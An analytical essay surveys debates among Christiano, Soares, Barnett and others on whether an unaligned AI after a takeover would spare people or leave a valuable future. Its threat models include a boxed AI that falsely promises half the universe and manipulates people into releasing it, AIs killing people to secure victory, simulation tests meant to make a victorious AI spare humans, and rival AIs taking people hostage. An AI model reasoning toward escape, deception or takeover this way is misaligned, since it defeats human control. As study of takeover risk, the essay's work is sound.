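Christiano expects artificial agents to have some concern for people mainly because people have some concern for weaker creatures. He thinks humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on giving such creatures what they want. Humans are the only minds this capable that anyone has observed, so he starts from roughly even odds that another kind of mind would care a little too. Arguments about the accidents that made our ancestors kind might lower those odds, but he doesn't see how they could lower them to near zero. Selection would only weakly disfavor a trait that uses so few resources.

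He also thinks that untidy values make some concern more likely. Suppose an AI ends up with 1,000 independent drives of equal strength, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a concern for any weaker creatures it meets. The chance that the AI has at least one such drive is about 63%. A single drive would have a thousandth of the influence on the AI's decisions, far more than the trillionth that might be needed.

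Soares replied that an AI could care about weaker creatures in many ways, but that few of those ways would be good for people. If only one such concern in 100 would give people lives they wanted, the chance falls from 63% to about 1%. Both figures are probably too high, because the drives would come from the same training and so wouldn't be independent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows how the two men could agree that some concern is fairly likely and still disagree about how much it would help people.

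### Concern for the wrong thing

An AI that granted wishes, for example, might leave only the most careful people alive and well. One that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares suspects humans would do no better. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. An AI might similarly keep something like people, but altered to suit its taste.

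This could happen with the logarithmic agent. Suppose it gives a millionth of its resources to "beings like humans", and redesigned beings provide ten times as much of whatever it likes about us with the same resources. Its returns diminish as the whole group gets more, but it will always do better by giving resources to the redesigned beings than to real people, so real people will get none of the millionth.

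Christiano answered that people who try to help others usually try something else if the others hate the help. He added that respecting what someone wants tends to include letting them run their own life, and doesn't require working out what they would want after perfect reflection. Soares worried less about help that people would obviously hate than about people whose preferences aren't consistent, who might agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. His example was teenagers with the power to commit permanently to their foolish philosophies.

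Christiano has the better argument about survival, because almost any concern for what people want would include their wish not to die. Soares moved somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive but warp them. Soares's argument is stronger on whether those people would live well, which the first standard also requires.

Even real kindness might not save people. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and thought complete indifference was one of the less likely causes. An AI might kill people while it was still weak, to carry out a threat or to make sure it won. It might also have a stronger preference that conflicted with their survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre.

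### Bargaining with an AI that doesn't care

People might still try to bargain with an AI that had no concern for them. In 2022, Soares considered a paperclip-making AI, locked in a box, that promises people half the universe if they let it out. Suppose they study it, decide there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word, and open the box because a 50% chance of half the universe is better than their alternatives. They would also have let out an AI that planned to betray them, because it would have looked the same, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that kept its promise.

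The bargain works only if people can tell an AI that will keep its promise from one that won't, so that they release only the first kind. Soares thinks anyone who understood artificial minds that well could build one that was good to people without a bargain. He also expects that a superintelligent AI would manipulate people into releasing it.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* replies that simulations could give the AI a reason to spare people. It assumes that humanity eventually builds an AI that shares its values and goes on to control a large part of the universe. In one version, described by Christiano, people who had succeeded could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and give real resources to the ones that behaved kindly.

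An AI that had really won would then have to consider that it might be in a test. Suppose it gives this a chance of one in 1,000, the reward for sparing people in the test is a hundred-thousandth of a universe, and sparing them in reality means giving up a billionth of one. Its expected gain from sparing them is ten times its expected loss, even if it only cares about paperclips. But the argument works only if people succeed somewhere and the AI can't tell the test from reality. Soares finds hopes of this kind implausible. They are also a poor substitute for making the AI care about people, since their strength depends on how likely people are to succeed at that.

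### When an AI's future would be good by our lights

The second standard doesn't require people to control the future. In 2018, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs (ones that don't share human preferences) would use the universe in a way we should be happy about. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned AI's future is worth 1, a good successor's future must be worth at least 0.9.

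People who feel that any AI descendants would deserve the universe often compare them to children. Christiano thinks it is just as reasonable to compare them to companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxies maximising something like profit, and it isn't obvious that this would have any value. He also warns against confusing an AI that deserves kind treatment with one that would make good choices. A conscious AI could suffer if people mistreated it, yet want a future with no value.

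Christiano's best candidate for a good successor is a civilisation with a history like ours. People would simulate an Earth, wait for evolution to produce a civilisation slightly less mature than their own, then show it the real world and let it take over. This resembles Kwa's proposal to rerun human evolution, but his argument relies partly on fairness. If every civilisation did the same, each would give up its own world and receive another, and all of them might avoid a serious risk of extinction.

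Selfish civilisations could exploit the arrangement by accepting a new world and keeping their old one. People would therefore have to test whether the simulated civilisation would make the same offer to others. If only one in ten passed, the search would take ten times the resources. One critic doubted that people could predict an alien society's decisions well enough, and thought doing so might be as hard as alignment. Christiano was more optimistic, because people could run parts of the simulation many times under different conditions.

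He doubts that the details of the history matter much. He thinks it unlikely that a civilisation would become less valuable because its planets were 10% smaller or its designers had made the early conditions more favourable to life. This is an intuition, and Darwin's bees are a reason to be careful about which details we dismiss. Another critic observed that a civilisation we would be glad to hand the universe to must already share our values at some level. That seems right, but the shared values could be broad, such as fairness and curiosity, and the civilisation might disagree with us about almost everything else.

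Christiano guessed that what unaligned AIs as a whole did with the universe would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, though he thought the true figure could be zero or more than 90%. He would still much rather build an aligned AI, because people could then take their time and hand over control later if they decided it was right.

### Whether unaligned AIs could be worth as much as people

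Matthew Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs. He describes how the future could remain about as good even if people lost control or died out, whereas Christiano and Soares discussed how people might survive while most of the future was lost. Barnett argues from total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most wellbeing, whoever has it.

An AI that wanted paperclips might enjoy making them, just as a person enjoys a luxury watch, and Barnett doesn't think the watch is a worthier goal. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. AIs that learn from human writing would probably pick up many human ideas about what matters. People are not very good utilitarians. They breed animals to eat them, and few want to fill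 the universe with happy beings. Barnett concludes that aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral by total utilitarian standards, though he thinks it is clearly valuable for people alive today.

One reply is that wellbeing produced as a by-product would be trivial compared with wellbeing produced deliberately. Suppose a computer designed for good experiences yields 100 times as much wellbeing as one designed for anything else. If people spend 10% of their resources on such computers and an AI spends none, the people's future is about 11 times as good (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9). Barnett answers that AIs might also seek intense happiness, for themselves or for others, and that nobody has shown they would do so less than people.

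Another reply uses a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible values, and humans hold 1,000 of them, including yours. An AI that gave every human value equal weight would give yours a weight of one in 1,000. An unaligned AI with values chosen at random from the million would give yours an average weight of one in a million. Barnett asked in response whether the same reasoning should make us dread the next generation, whose values will also differ from ours.

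The comparison with children has some merit, because utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago and could disappear again. But children inherit human drives as well as human culture. An AI trained on human writing inherits the culture but may lack the drives, so its values would be neither random nor the result of ordinary generational change. Barnett's argument is most plausible for AIs that are conscious and have learned to care about experience, and much weaker for AIs that only know what people say about experience.

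### One flawed agent or many

Many people feel safer with several imperfect AIs than with one. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but has trouble finding a good argument for it. If value is fragile, having more AIs makes it only slightly more likely that one of them has exactly the right values. The AIs might also merge their goals and act as a single agent. Rivalry might stop each from optimising to extremes, but he can't think of a convincing example, and an AI with rivals still does the best it can with the options it has.

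Whether a little concern for people would be enough depends partly on whether the standard is human survival or the value of the whole future. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of caring about people, and the future is worth something only where an AI that cares is in charge. With one AI, people have a 10% chance of survival. If ten AIs divide the universe equally and their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one cares, and a tenth of the universe is far more than people need. But the expected share controlled by AIs that care is still 10%, so dividing power doesn't raise the expected value of the future if value is proportional to resources.

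The same arithmetic applies to malice. If each AI has a 1% chance of wanting to harm people, the chance that at least one of ten does is almost 10%. Treating the AIs as independent is also optimistic, given how much today's language models agree with one another.

A group of AIs could also fight each other. Christiano thinks this is the most likely way for people to die after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole, but it could give one of them a much larger share than its rivals. An AI that would gladly give up a billionth of the universe to protect people might not risk losing a war to protect them.

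### Trade between value systems

If the agents don't fight, they could trade. Forethought compares this to a collector who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's money, because other owners would rather have the cash. Similarly, a minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, if good treatment cost little.

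Trade is most useful when the same resources can serve both sides. Suppose one group values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each controls half the universe. If they stay apart, each gets 50% of what it would get from the whole universe. If they can instead fill the whole universe with beings who are 90% as blissful as the first group would like and 90% as wise as the second would like, each gets 90%.

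Similar values can make compromise harder. Two people who both care most about worship but follow different gods have little to offer each other, since they can't devote the same temple entirely to both gods. Either of them could more easily make a deal with someone who mainly cares about forests. An AI with almost human values could have the same problem with people. If it wanted as many happy minds as possible but had a slightly different idea of happiness, it would want the same galaxies that people wanted, and there might be no compromise that satisfied both.

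Several other conditions have to hold. Someone with the right values must have some bargaining power, which is less likely if only a few people or AIs control everything. The parties need enforceable contracts, which superintelligent advisers might make possible. A majority must not ban what a minority values. Forethought adds that timing matters, because people who would be satisfied with a comfortable life today might want ever more resources once they were rich.

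The greatest danger is threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture a great many of them unless an animal lover gave in to their demands. Whether or not the animal lover gave in, they would be worse off than if the other person had never existed. Suppose agents use 99% of the universe's resources for good things and 1% to carry out threats. If each unit used for threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit of the rest does good, the harm slightly outweighs the good. Forethought thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that means giving up a lot, but doubts that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

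An AI's slight concern for people could even endanger them. If one powerful AI cares about people and its rival doesn't, the rival can threaten to hurt them unless the first AI hands over resources. Nobody would have a reason to take people hostage if no powerful agent cared what happened to them.
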